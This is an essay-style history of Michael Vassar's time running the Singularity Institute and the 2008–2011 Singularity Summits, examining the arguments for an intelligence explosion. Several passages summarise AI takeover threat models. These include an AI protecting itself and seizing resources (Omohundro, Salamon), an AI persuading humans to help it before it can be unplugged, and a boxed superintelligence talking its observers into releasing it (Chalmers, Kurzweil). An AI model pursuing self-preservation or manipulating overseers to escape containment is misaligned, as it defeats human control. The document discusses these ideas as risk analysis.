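# Michael Vassar and the Singularity Summits, 2008 to 2011

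## The Singularity Institute, the 2008 Summit in San Jose and Vassar's appointment

Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American nonprofit, from early 2009 until about January 2012. The Institute worked on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, and on how to stop them from doing enormous harm. Its best-known activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012 and was then the main public gathering on advanced AI and its dangers. In January 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Old posts on its website, including those from Vassar's time, now show the new name in place of the original.

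Three Summits took place while Vassar was president, in New York in 2009, San Francisco in 2010 and New York again in 2011. Other people ran the previous Summit, in San Jose in October 2008, so it is the natural baseline for judging what Vassar changed.

### What the Institute feared

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000. Its stated purpose in tax filings up to 2006, as quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The Institute used "Friendly" to describe an AI that reliably acts for the good of people. In 2007 the stated purpose became developing safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can reason and learn across the same range of tasks as people) and supporting a research community around it.

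The Institute's plan to build a version of the thing it feared drew criticism from outside. In April 2006 Kip Werking, commenting on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, complained that the Institute's members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, who had joined the Institute as advocacy director in 2004, answered that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then asked why people who expected a disaster would want to hurry it along, and quoted the Institute's own website on accelerating the Singularity. Tyler Emerson, the executive director, conceded that parts of the website were four or five years out of date. He said the aim was to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if the research showed that it was. This aim rested on the assumption that somebody would probably build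 a self-improving machine sooner or later, so a careful group had better be ready. Werking accepted the assumption but still asked why the Institute did not work for delay. Emerson thanked him for the discussion and took the point no further.

The fear depends on a particular meaning of "Singularity", and speakers at the Summits used several. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, belongs to the school of accelerating change. On this view, each advance in technology speeds up the next, so technology improves along smooth, usually exponential curves, which a forecaster can extend to date future inventions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to be taken for a person. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who coined the term,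 used it to mean a point in time beyond which the future can't be predicted, because nobody can foresee what a much smarter mind will do.

Yudkowsky's own school took its idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can produce greater intelligence, each gain helps to bring about the next in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared this to nuclear fission, where the outcome depends on how many further reactions each one sets off. Suppose that one improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size. If *k* is 0.9, a first improvement yields ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out, while if *k* is 1.1, the hundredth round alone brings nearly 14,000. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that *k* would exceed 1. The comparison shows what would follow if it did, but gives no reason to think that it would. Forethought's more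 recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, any of which might speed up progress.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the schools support one another only in their mild forms. Extending today's curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that no one can predict what happens after that point. It also contradicts Good, because progress should then be far faster than the old curve. The difference matters for safety because steady exponential progress gives people decades of warning, whereas a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, Yudkowsky's example at the 2007 Summit, would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

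The science writer Bailey (2007) covered the same Summit for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* There, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason beyond speed why a self-improving AI could be dangerous. He argued that it would act as an ultra-rational economic agent, whatever its goal. It would use resources efficiently, protect itself and its goal from destruction, acquire more resources and look for new ways to achieve its goal, so it could compete with people without being hostile to them.

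### From Stanford to San Jose

The first Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. The press release in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006) named Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as host and the Institute as one of several co-sponsors, and Emerson corrected a blogger who had called the Institute the main force behind the event. (By 2008 the publicity credited Emerson, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as founders.) Sceptics such as Douglas Hofstadter and Bill McKibben shared the programme with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. According to one attendee's account in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, more than 1,800 seats were filled and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. The 2007 Summit, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, drew about 600.

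These events brought press coverage but not much money. Yudkowsky admitted as much in his notice for the next one, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), which warned that registration would cost "actual money this year". Donors including Thiel promised two dollars for every dollar of registration. A commenter on the notice put the cost of the Stanford event at $110,000, all of it paid by the Institute and sponsors, and ticket income in 2007 at $50,000. The ticket figure conflicts with *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the Institute's tax filings, according to which the Summit was free until 2008. But the same review dates the Institute's first income from the Summit to 2007, so the commenter is probably right, and 2008 was not the first year of paid tickets. The open attempt to raise funds through the event was new that year.

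The 2008 Summit ran from nine to five on 25 October at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. It sold out at 500 places, fewer than a third of the number at the Stanford Summit. The organisers announced 21 speakers. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a list of recordings from every year, has 15 sessions for 2008, an average of at most about half an hour each.

Most of the day was about whether and when the Singularity would come. Wood (2008), who attended, described the event in *The Singularity will go mainstream*. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, described advances that would keep Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) going until at least 2020. Dharmendra Modha of IBM said that his laboratory had simulated a rat's brain at a tenth of its natural speed and expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018, which did not happen. Vinge stood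 by a forecast of 2030, barring major disasters, but called trendline analysis "seriously doomed" and recommended that planners think in scenarios.

The science journalist John Horgan was the main dissenter. He listed fields where progress had been flat, among them nuclear fusion, gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness, and complained of rhetoric better suited to religion. Kurzweil replied that only information technologies grow exponentially, and that medicine was becoming one. He had given much the same answer in 2007, when Google's Peter Norvig observed that world economic output and life expectancy were rising steadily but not accelerating. The reply protects the theory from such counterexamples, but it also means the theory implies little about any field until somebody has shown that the field has become an information technology. Horgan's examples hardly bear on the intelligence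 explosion. Slow progress in fusion might delay a self-improving machine, but it is no evidence about what such a machine could do once it existed.

Four of the announced speakers have no recording on MIRI's list: Ruzena Bajcsy, Marvin Minsky, Thiel and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given two talks in 2007, one of them on the challenge of Friendly AI. In the 2008 recordings, the Institute was represented by Ben Goertzel, its director of research, who presented OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Wood's highlights include nothing on machines overpowering people either. Neither source is a full transcript, but the Institute's central worry seems to have received little attention at its conference.

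The announcement in Klein (2008), *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, lists Emerson as the curator and the contact for enquiries. Two days after the event, Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, thanked Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein, Jonas Lamis, Gyale Young and other volunteers for running it. Vassar was not yet president, and his name is not in the announced line-up, the list of recordings or Modha's thanks. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Summit 2008 to explore future of human technological progress* (2008) also advertised a separate Emerging Tech Workshop without naming its speakers. Vassar may have taken part in the workshop, but no evidence supports this.

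### Vassar takes over

Vassar announced himself as president on the Institute's blog on 16 February 2009, in a post titled *Introducing Myself*. He had been taking over the management for a few weeks, and he asked volunteers, donors and researchers to write to him instead of Emerson. He gave no reason for the change.

By his own account Vassar had a first degree in biochemistry and an MBA from Drexel University. He had worked in several laboratories, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and at the insurance firm Aon, and had served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan. He came to the Institute from SirGroovy.com, a music-licensing company where he was founder and chief strategist. He had supported the Institute since its founding and played what he called a major role in arranging matching funds for its 2007 fundraising challenge. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*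 page, which dates from his time at the music company, lists that grant as $200,000.

His earlier writing was mostly about nanotechnology. In "Corporate Cornucopia" Vassar considered molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building almost any kind of goods cheaply and with molecular precision. He argued that it would be the largest commercial opportunity in history, but so sudden, so easy to copy and so useful to armies that no developer could count on capturing the value. Companies would therefore pursue it more slowly than a simple estimate of profits suggests. He also saw safety reasons to prevent its unrestricted use. He wrote an analysis of the risks with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. According to the Lifeboat page, he worried about unfriendly AI and supported the Institute's central plan, Friendly AI, but was "concerned about the realism of this approach".

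### The strategy of February 2009

In the post, Vassar began his plans with the Summit, which he counted among the Institute's successes and meant to build on. He wrote far more about research. He wanted the Institute to publish more work like Yudkowsky's two chapters in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, give grants to outside scholars (his example was Shane Legg, who wrote "Machine Super-Intelligence") and recruit research fellows. He did not mention OpenCog. According to Timelines, the Institute put less weight on that project after Emerson left.

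The donor who reviewed the tax filings listed five papers by the Institute's fellows and visitors for 2009, on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics, and judged the year both more productive and cheaper than 2008. At least one of the papers described work that had begun a year before Vassar arrived, so he does not deserve all the credit.

That work was a piece of software, and it was Vassar's first example of what he called "indirect, meta-level contributions", as opposed to "object-level problems". Object-level work would address the subject itself, such as how to design a safe AI. Meta-level work would improve how people reason about the subject, by exposing contradictions in their forecasts or finding out what experts really think. The argument for starting with meta-level work is that people cannot choose sensibly between research projects while they are confused about when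 AI will arrive and what might happen first, though better reasoning about a danger does not by itself reduce it.

The software was The Uncertain Future, a web application that Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) described in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They complained that futurists tend to tell one vivid story and attach no probability to it. The application instead split the question of when human-level AI would arrive into parts, including how long Moore's Law would last, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war was. For each part, the user read what experts had said and then drew a probability curve. A Bayes net, which models how some variables influence others, combined the curves into an overall forecast.

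Users could find that their favourite story was less likely than they had thought. Suppose, as an invented example, that a story needs five independent things to go as expected, each with a probability of 80 per cent. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users the main storyline held only a minority of the probability. The designers had fixed the structure of the net in advance, so users could change the numbers but not the assumptions about what influenced what. The result could therefore be consistent and still wrong. Rayhawk and colleagues called the work an early trial with many simplifications.

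The Institute released a beta version of the application in December 2009, ten months after Vassar's post, and opened the source code in February 2011. Its reception was modest, to judge by a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *The Uncertain Future*. One user answered the questions and got a 90 per cent chance of some form of AI by 2070 and a 48 per cent chance that a catastrophe would disrupt research before then, but did not "deeply endorse" the figures. The user also found no questions about energy supply and no proper way to enter pessimism about genetic enhancement. Another complained that the boxes kept reverting to their old values, and gave up because the script ran badly and, after about the sixth question, no longer explained what the values meant. In 2013 a commenter pointed out that the application depended on Java in the browser, which the commenter called "effectively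 dead".

The survey is harder to trace. Vassar wrote that the Institute was conducting "expert elicitation research", a structured way of collecting experts' probability judgments, on the timing and risks of advanced AI, and that it would cover opinion inside and outside universities. No published survey matches that description. The closest is one conducted a few weeks later at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, and reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Ben Goertzel was still the Institute's director of research, and the survey form, which the team adapted from a study of climate experts, had "expert elicitation" in its file name. These details suggest a link to Vassar's plan, but nothing confirms it. The survey was also much narrower than the one he described, with 21 respondents, all from the conference, whose attendees work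 on AGI and are likelier than most to think it is near. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040.

The Institute returned to the subject when two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature for past predictions about AI. *How We're Predicting AI* analysed the 95 that gave a timeline. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. The survey Vassar had in mind would have shown what dates experts believed in, but this evidence suggests it would have done little to help the Institute work out how much time there was.

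## New York 2009: a larger programme and the case that AI could overwhelm people

The first Summit under Vassar ran for two days instead of one, on 3 and 4 October 2009, at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. *Conference sessions* (2009), a timetable posted by someone planning to attend, lists 31 talks, conversations and panels besides the introduction, about twice the number recorded in San Jose. A weekend ticket cost $498 and more than 800 people came, according to Myers's Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* (2009).

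Vassar was responsible for organising the event, according to the notes to Cobb (2009), *October 21, 2009 Episode*, a podcast on which he and Anissimov discussed it afterwards. He was also the press contact on the Singularity Institute's (2009) announcement. In July, in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he said that moving to New York would open the Summit to the East Coast and Europe. He said the Summit would also cover more subjects: consciousness and mind uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), life extension, quantum computing, brain-machine interfaces, forecasting methods and the future of the scientific method. He described them all as issues related to the Singularity and gave no other reason for including them.

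Some of the new subjects were more prominent than others. Uploading had two full talks on the first morning. Scientific method, on which Vassar would speak the following year, had three short talks and a panel early on Sunday. Ari Schulman, who was live-blogging for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, considered the early Sunday talks peripheral and skipped them. The best-known speaker on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies how accurate experts' predictions are, was announced in July but is missing from the timetable.

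The clearest change from 2008 was more attention to the danger from AI, the Institute's own subject, which had been almost absent in San Jose. Anna Salamon, one of the Institute's research fellows, opened and closed the conference with talks on that danger, and Yudkowsky spoke on cognitive biases and giant risks.

Before the event, the economist Robin Hanson, who was one of the speakers, observed in *Singularity PR Dupes?* (Hanson, 2009) that most of the distinguished speakers would talk on their usual topics. Only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon would directly address the controversial claims, all of them in favour. He suspected that the organisers hoped to make those claims credible by having credible people appear alongside their advocates. One commenter more or less conceded this by replying that raising the status of futurism would help Hanson's own career.

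Ned Seeman, a New York University chemist who builds structures out of DNA, fits Hanson's description well. He told Scienceline, in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009), that he wasn't sure why the organisers had invited him and had not really heard of the Singularity. But Hanson was wrong about the philosopher David Chalmers, who went straight to the argument for an intelligence explosion. Not everyone in the audience was credulous, either. Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009*, in Discover, reported that when the engineer Itamar Arel suggested that AGI might be ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most people disagreed.

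### Vassar on stage

The timetable gave Vassar five minutes for an introduction. One attendee's notes on the opening contain only housekeeping announcements from an unnamed speaker, so they don't show what Vassar said. Late on Sunday, he moderated a half-hour discussion between Thiel, Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to stop people from ageing.

Schulman reported in The New Atlantis that Vassar asked Thiel, Yudkowsky and de Grey when each had realised that he wanted to change the world. Thiel said he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur, and found it natural to join in once he learned about the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that after he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". De Grey said he had given up hoping to be a great pianist because there were already plenty of those, and was later horrified to discover that nobody was working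 on ageing.

Vassar then asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. De Grey chose other threats to human survival, and Yudkowsky chose the study of human rationality. Thiel chose competition, which he thought could go too far and crush people. Schulman recorded only one disagreement, about how to persuade people. De Grey favoured embarrassing those who defend ageing, while Thiel preferred to explain his views patiently, since people may have deep-seated reasons for theirs.

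Khan found the session funny. Schulman thought it was about personalities instead of ideas, and he had a point, because the panelists had a substantive disagreement to discuss. A few hours earlier, Thiel had told the audience that his greatest worry was the Singularity taking too long, since rich countries needed rapid technological progress to keep their economies growing. Yudkowsky feared that it would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. The two fears are compatible, but they lead to different answers about how much delay is worth accepting for safety, a question Werking had put to the Institute in 2006. By Schulman's account, Vassar did not ask Thiel and Yudkowsky about it.

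### As powerless as jellyfish

Vassar was blunter about the danger when speaking to the press, saying that people living after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". The remark appeared in an article reposted as *Calling all transhumanists* (2009), in Myers's piece and in Flavorwire's *Man vs. Machine* (2009). *Calling all transhumanists* also gave his odds of the Singularity happening as just under 25 per cent by 2040 and 70 per cent by 2060, leaving aside the chance of nuclear war or a collapse of civilisation. Both dates are well after Kurzweil's 2029.

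None of the three articles gave his reasons. On its own, the comparison is about power. A jellyfish cannot understand what people are doing, bargain with them or stop them. Yet jellyfish survive despite human dominance, largely because people have little use for them. Someone living comfortably under a Friendly AI might be just as powerless. The comparison also assumes that people stay as they are, whereas Kurzweil expected them to merge gradually with their machines until most of their thinking took place in artificial parts.

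Salamon argued in the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everybody, and that a controlled one could save them. The third claim rests, like Omohundro's argument in 2007, on an AI's need for resources. A sufficiently capable AI would probably find a better use for the atoms in people. Salamon argued against the hope that it would ignore humans as humans ignore ants, because people have left less and less alone as they have learned to do more. She also argued against the hope that it would keep people as trading partners, because it could design better ones.

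The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram was less worried. According to the Popular Science posts collected in Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*, he expected AI to come from searching through the space of possible programs, and did not think it would immediately threaten human extinction. The reporter explained this by asking how killing people could help a program whose only purpose was to find new knowledge. Salamon's argument applies even to such a program, because finding knowledge takes computing power, and computers take material and energy. The argument is weaker for an AI with a modest goal that it could complete and then stop. She would have had to show that the first powerful systems were unlikely to have such goals.

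### "The stupidest a system could be"

The jellyfish comparison also depends on a very large gap between people and machines. On this point Salamon quoted Vassar: "Humans are the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent." The wording is probably right, because it is the same in *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (Wood, 2009) and the other attendee's notes.

The notes are rough, but the reasoning around the quotation is clear enough to reconstruct. Evolution increased intelligence slowly, in small, undirected steps. Perhaps 100,000 years ago, people became just intelligent enough to build up culture, with each generation learning from the last. Culture then changed so much faster than genes that evolution had no time to make people much more intelligent. People should therefore still be close to the level of intelligence at which culture first became possible.

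This is a good argument for a weaker conclusion than Vassar's. People differ in intelligence, so the average person can't literally be at the minimum. The threshold is also hard to place. In the notes, Salamon describes generally intelligent agents as those able to build tools, but human ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years ago, with much smaller brains. By that standard, evolution continued well past the threshold. The argument works better if the threshold is cumulative culture. Even then, 100,000 years is about 4,000 generations, and culture may have favoured the people who were best at learning.

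Even if people are near the bottom of the scale of intelligence, that doesn't show how high the scale goes. To address this, Salamon turned to AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every computable pattern that fits its data and uses them all to predict what comes next. She suggested that it could work out the laws of physics from a video of the auditorium. AIXI shows how much information people fail to extract from what they see, but no real computer can run it, so it is poor evidence about what anyone could build. Vassar's argument does give a reason not to expect machines to stop at the human level. People stopped there because culture overtook evolution, and nothing comparable would hold back engineers who could go on improving a program.

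The same argument is awkward for the Institute, because if people are barely capable of general intelligence, they may be barely capable of designing it. That would delay the danger, but they would also be badly equipped to design it safely, and Salamon said they would have to get it right the first time.

Vassar's line also doesn't imply that any of this would happen quickly. Salamon's case for speed relied on other premises, chiefly that software is easy to copy and edit. Once one digital mind existed, a second would need only more hardware. If it ran on an ordinary personal computer, there could soon be billions. Researchers could test a change to such a mind in minutes, whereas raising and educating a person takes about 20 years, and the improved minds could join in the research. Copying is the strongest part of this argument, because it would matter even if no machine were smarter than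 a person, but it depends on the price of running each copy. Salamon also considered a first AI that cost a million dollars a day to run, and at that price copies would be scarce for some time.

### The reception

On Sunday afternoon Thiel asked the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. In his Reason article *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Bailey estimated from the raised hands that about 5 per cent chose robots killing everyone, 30 per cent chose terrorism with engineered diseases, and another 30 per cent chose the Singularity taking too long. His full set of estimates adds up to 110 per cent, so the figures are rough, but most of these people, who had paid $498 and heard Salamon the day before, were more worried about a scenario other than killer robots. Some may have accepted her argument but thought the danger remote, which would be consistent with Vassar's own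 odds for 2040.

Bailey set out the argument seriously. Stuart Fox, in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), also explained it fairly, then ended with a joke that people might survive if they let their robot overlord win at beer pong. Glenn Derene of Popular Mechanics, whose piece Ross also excerpted, promised to unplug any self-improving computer and take a baseball bat to it. Salamon had anticipated this response, arguing that an AI that can communicate with people can persuade some of them to act for it, so it may have human help before anyone tries to unplug it. Myers quoted a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended and who said that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. His remark is some evidence that the idea had reached few computer scientists, but it has no bearing on whether the idea was true.

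Schulman was the most persistent critic. In The New Atlantis he called Salamon's talk a "fairly standard" speech on promise and peril, and complained at the end of the first day that the talks were dry, often not very relevant, and too short for anything but an overview. His closing assessment, which the blogger Al Fin quoted at length in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), praised the smooth organisation but found the proceedings full of celebrity worship. He wrote that the Singularity was a movement whose members had come to discuss it, but they got a succession of lectures, and many were frustrated that they could not ask questions.

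This criticism has more to do with Vassar's choices than the jokes do. Fitting 31 sessions into two days left most speakers with half an hour or less. Khan noticed that Salamon had to hurry at the end, when she came to how people might control an intelligence explosion. The larger programme left less time for the argument the Institute most wanted people to understand.

### What came of Chalmers's talk

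Schulman thought Chalmers's talk "far and away the best" of the first day, and Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, named him the day's star speaker. Chalmers proposed evolving AI inside a sealed simulation and releasing it only if it turned out well. Kurzweil objected that nobody could judge the AI's character without observing it, and that a much cleverer mind would notice the observers and persuade them to let it out. Salamon's proposal avoided this problem, at least in principle, by giving the AI good goals from the start instead of confining it.

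The talk led to a long paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, *The Singularity*. In a footnote, Chalmers (2010) wrote that the invitation to the Summit had spurred him to think further about the subject, and he thanked Vassar, among others, for comments. He wanted to state the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He argued that there will be human-level AI, that if so there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person, and that if so there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop. He was more cautious than Vassar about dates. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

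Chalmers identified the weakest point of the argument as what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It is a counterpart to Yudkowsky's claim about *k*. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains are instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Vassar's line about human stupidity suggests that machines could become more intelligent than people, but it gives no indication of how hard each further increase would be, so it doesn't help determine which case is more likely.

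The journal later published 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. This was considerable attention for an idea that academics had mostly left to internet forums, and it is the best evidence that Vassar's wider programme achieved something.

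One of the responses, by Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, criticised an argument of Chalmers's that was close to Vassar's. Chalmers had reasoned that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, people should be able to do it faster on purpose. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on hardly any planets, observers would still find themselves on one where it had, so its evolution on Earth is weak evidence that the process is easy. Chalmers accepted that this doubt was serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary, and relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a brain. Vassar's claim survives the objection because it depends on evolution having been slow, not on it having been easy. But if intelligence was a rare accident, the low threshold he described may still be very hard for a machine to reach.

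## San Francisco 2010: Vassar's talk on science and the Singularity

Vassar had mostly let others make the arguments in New York. At the next Summit, on 14 and 15 August 2010 at the Hyatt Regency in San Francisco, he gave a full talk called "The Darwinian Method". In it he made his fullest argument at any Summit, about how anyone could know whether to expect a Singularity when nobody has ever seen one.

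Vassar also hosted the summit, and Amy Willey was one of the organisers. Biology took up much of the programme. The biophysicist Gregory Stock spoke on the evolution of post-human intelligence, the biologist Dennis Bray on what cells can do that robots can't, and Goertzel on using AI against ageing. Bray also debated the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski on whether anyone would soon emulate biological systems realistically. None of the first twelve recordings to appear online has a title about the danger from AI, although titles are only a rough guide to what people said.

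### Scholars and sceptics

Vassar distinguished two ways of finding things out. In what he called scholarly science, a person reads widely, gathers varied experience and looks for convergence among well-informed people. Historians work this way. If Greek, Persian and Egyptian chronicles all record the same eclipse, a historian has good reason to believe it happened without running an experiment.

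The method fails when the sources share their mistakes. If the Greek and Persian chroniclers both copied the Egyptian one, three reports are worth no more than one. Vassar's term for the problem was correlated errors, and a little arithmetic, which is an illustration and not his, gives an idea of how much harm they do. Suppose ten judges estimate some quantity, each with a typical error of 10, which makes the variance (the typical error squared) 100. The average of *n* such judges has an error variance of

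variance × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the result is 100 × 0.1 = 10, so the average has a typical error of about 3.2. If *r* is 0.5, the result is 100 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 55, and the typical error is about 7.4. Adding judges hardly helps, because the first *r* in the bracket does not shrink as *n* grows. Even a million judges would leave an error of about 7.1.

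Shared errors are also hard to notice. In the same example, correlated errors leave the judges' estimates closer together than independent errors would, so the judges look more reliable even though they are less reliable.

Enlightenment science, Vassar's other method, is the sceptic's practice of accepting only what has passed explicit tests. It defends well against correlated errors, since a belief that everybody shares can still fail an experiment. But every test relies on assumptions, such as that an instrument is sound or that certain hypotheses are the ones worth testing. People who think they believe only what they have tested may never examine those assumptions.

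Some questions also can't be tested safely. Vassar's example was a red button that nobody should press to find out what it does. A strict sceptic has no tested belief about the button but must still decide whether to press it. It is sensible to ask who installed it, where the wires go and what similar buttons have done, and asking such questions is a form of scholarship. Building a superintelligent machine to see whether it is dangerous would be much like pressing the button.

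The example works well against anyone who treats "nobody has tested it" as a reason not to worry. It is less helpful about AI in practice, because a button has only two positions, while researchers can study weaker systems before they build stronger ones. It is hard to know how much they would learn, since a weak system may behave well only because it can't do much harm. Leaving a button alone also does no harm, whereas Thiel had told the previous Summit that slow progress was his greatest worry. Anyone weighing the harm of slow progress against the danger of AI needs to estimate how likely that danger is. If no safe test can settle this, the estimate has to come from scholarship, and no experiment would catch a mistake the scholars share.

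### What Darwin did

Vassar's remedy was to combine the two methods, with Darwin as his model. A person would form a hypothesis through scholarship and then derive predictions from it that a test could contradict.

Darwin's career fits the description. He read geologists and economists, wrote to pigeon breeders and collected evidence from fossils, embryos and the animals of remote islands. He also made predictions. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly a foot long, and inferred that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists described such a moth in 1903.

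Darwin's work also shows how hard it is to judge independence. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately while working on the other side of the world, but both men had read Thomas Malthus on population and credited him. Their agreement is still evidence because each had his own observations, though their conclusions were not entirely independent.

The combination is less new than its name suggests. William Whewell, a philosopher of science whom Darwin knew at Cambridge, wrote in 1840 about the "consilience" of evidence from different fields, and textbooks usually describe scientists as framing a hypothesis and then testing it. Vassar departed from Karl Popper's influential version of that account over how much a hypothesis is worth before it is tested. Popper held that how a scientist came by an idea gave it no support, whereas Vassar thought convergence among informed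 people was already a reason to believe it. The red button example supports Vassar's view, since someone who gave untested ideas no weight would have no reason not to press it.

Vassar had tried out much of this on 21 July, in a 52-minute talk at Google. The abstract of Vassar (2010), *What is Science?*, contrasts the "analytic method of the enlightenment" with the "synthetic method of romanticism", which he also identified with classical scholarship. He argued that people should use the two methods together, but that their practitioners had been at war "since Marx and Rousseau", and that this had been disastrous for Western thought. He again used Darwin as his case study.

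The historical claim is hard to assess, partly because the abstract doesn't identify the disasters and Rousseau died 40 years before Marx was born. Calling the synthetic method "scholarly" at the Summit made it easier to defend, because romanticism also suggests trusting feeling over evidence. The subtitle names global warming and evolution, but the abstract doesn't mention the Singularity. At the Summit, Vassar applied the theory to the Institute's own subject.

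### The case for expecting a Singularity

Vassar concluded that expecting a Singularity is both rational and scientific. His premises were that several thinkers had reached the idea independently, that there is a logical argument for it, and that there are data on exponential progress. These fit his method quite well, because they include the independent agreement a scholar looks for and the data a sceptic demands.

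The thinkers usually credited with the idea are the mathematician John von Neumann, Good and Vinge. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*, a long report from the Summit, described a concept that von Neumann suggested in the 1950s, Vinge expanded and Kurzweil carried into the new century. By that account, the later thinkers learned the idea from earlier ones and did not arrive at it independently.

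Von Neumann, Good and Vinge probably developed their ideas partly on their own and partly under the influence of others. Von Neumann's remark is known from a tribute that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Good published his argument in 1965, but he had worked during the war with Alan Turing, who was predicting by 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. Vinge was writing about the Singularity by 1983, and his well-known 1993 essay quotes both von Neumann and Good. All three were mathematicians with a close interest in computers, so if mathematicians tend to overrate what calculation can do, they may all have made the same mistake.

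They also had different things in mind. Von Neumann was talking about technological change in general, which is broader than either Good's idea or Vinge's. Yudkowsky had warned that such ideas support one another only in their mild forms. If he was right, their views converge on the mild claim that technology may one day change human life beyond recognition.

A scholar looking for convergence also has to count the people who considered the idea and were unconvinced, several of whom spoke to the same reporter. Hassabis, a neuroscientist who spoke at the Summit, told the Independent that he was interested in the Singularity but was not a "singularitarian". The futurist Max More said much the same, because the view seemed to him to rely on a single forecasting method. Stewart Brand, the environmentalist, thought people were right to call it the "Rapture of the Nerds".

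The logical argument is Good's case for an intelligence explosion. Its weak point is that logic can't settle how much each improvement contributes to the next (Yudkowsky's *k*). Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this at length in late 2008. Hanson expected improvements to come from many sources and spread through the economy, so that no single system would get far ahead of the others. Their collected debate includes a second, face-to-face round from 2011 and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, so the question was still open when Vassar spoke.

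Vinge put his own version more carefully. In a reply to commentators, he wrote that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for another few years, which is reason to take the possibility seriously but not enough reason to expect it.

The data on exponential progress were good, because Moore's Law had held for more than four decades. But inferring growth in intelligence from growth in transistor counts requires a further premise about how ability depends on computing power. In computer chess, for example, each doubling of speed tended to add a roughly constant number of rating points, so exponential growth in hardware produced only steady improvement in play. The trend also could not show whether an intelligence explosion was coming, because the graph up to 2010 would have looked the same if chips kept improving and no explosion ever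 came. To meet the standard of Darwin's moth, Vassar needed a prediction that would fail if he were wrong.

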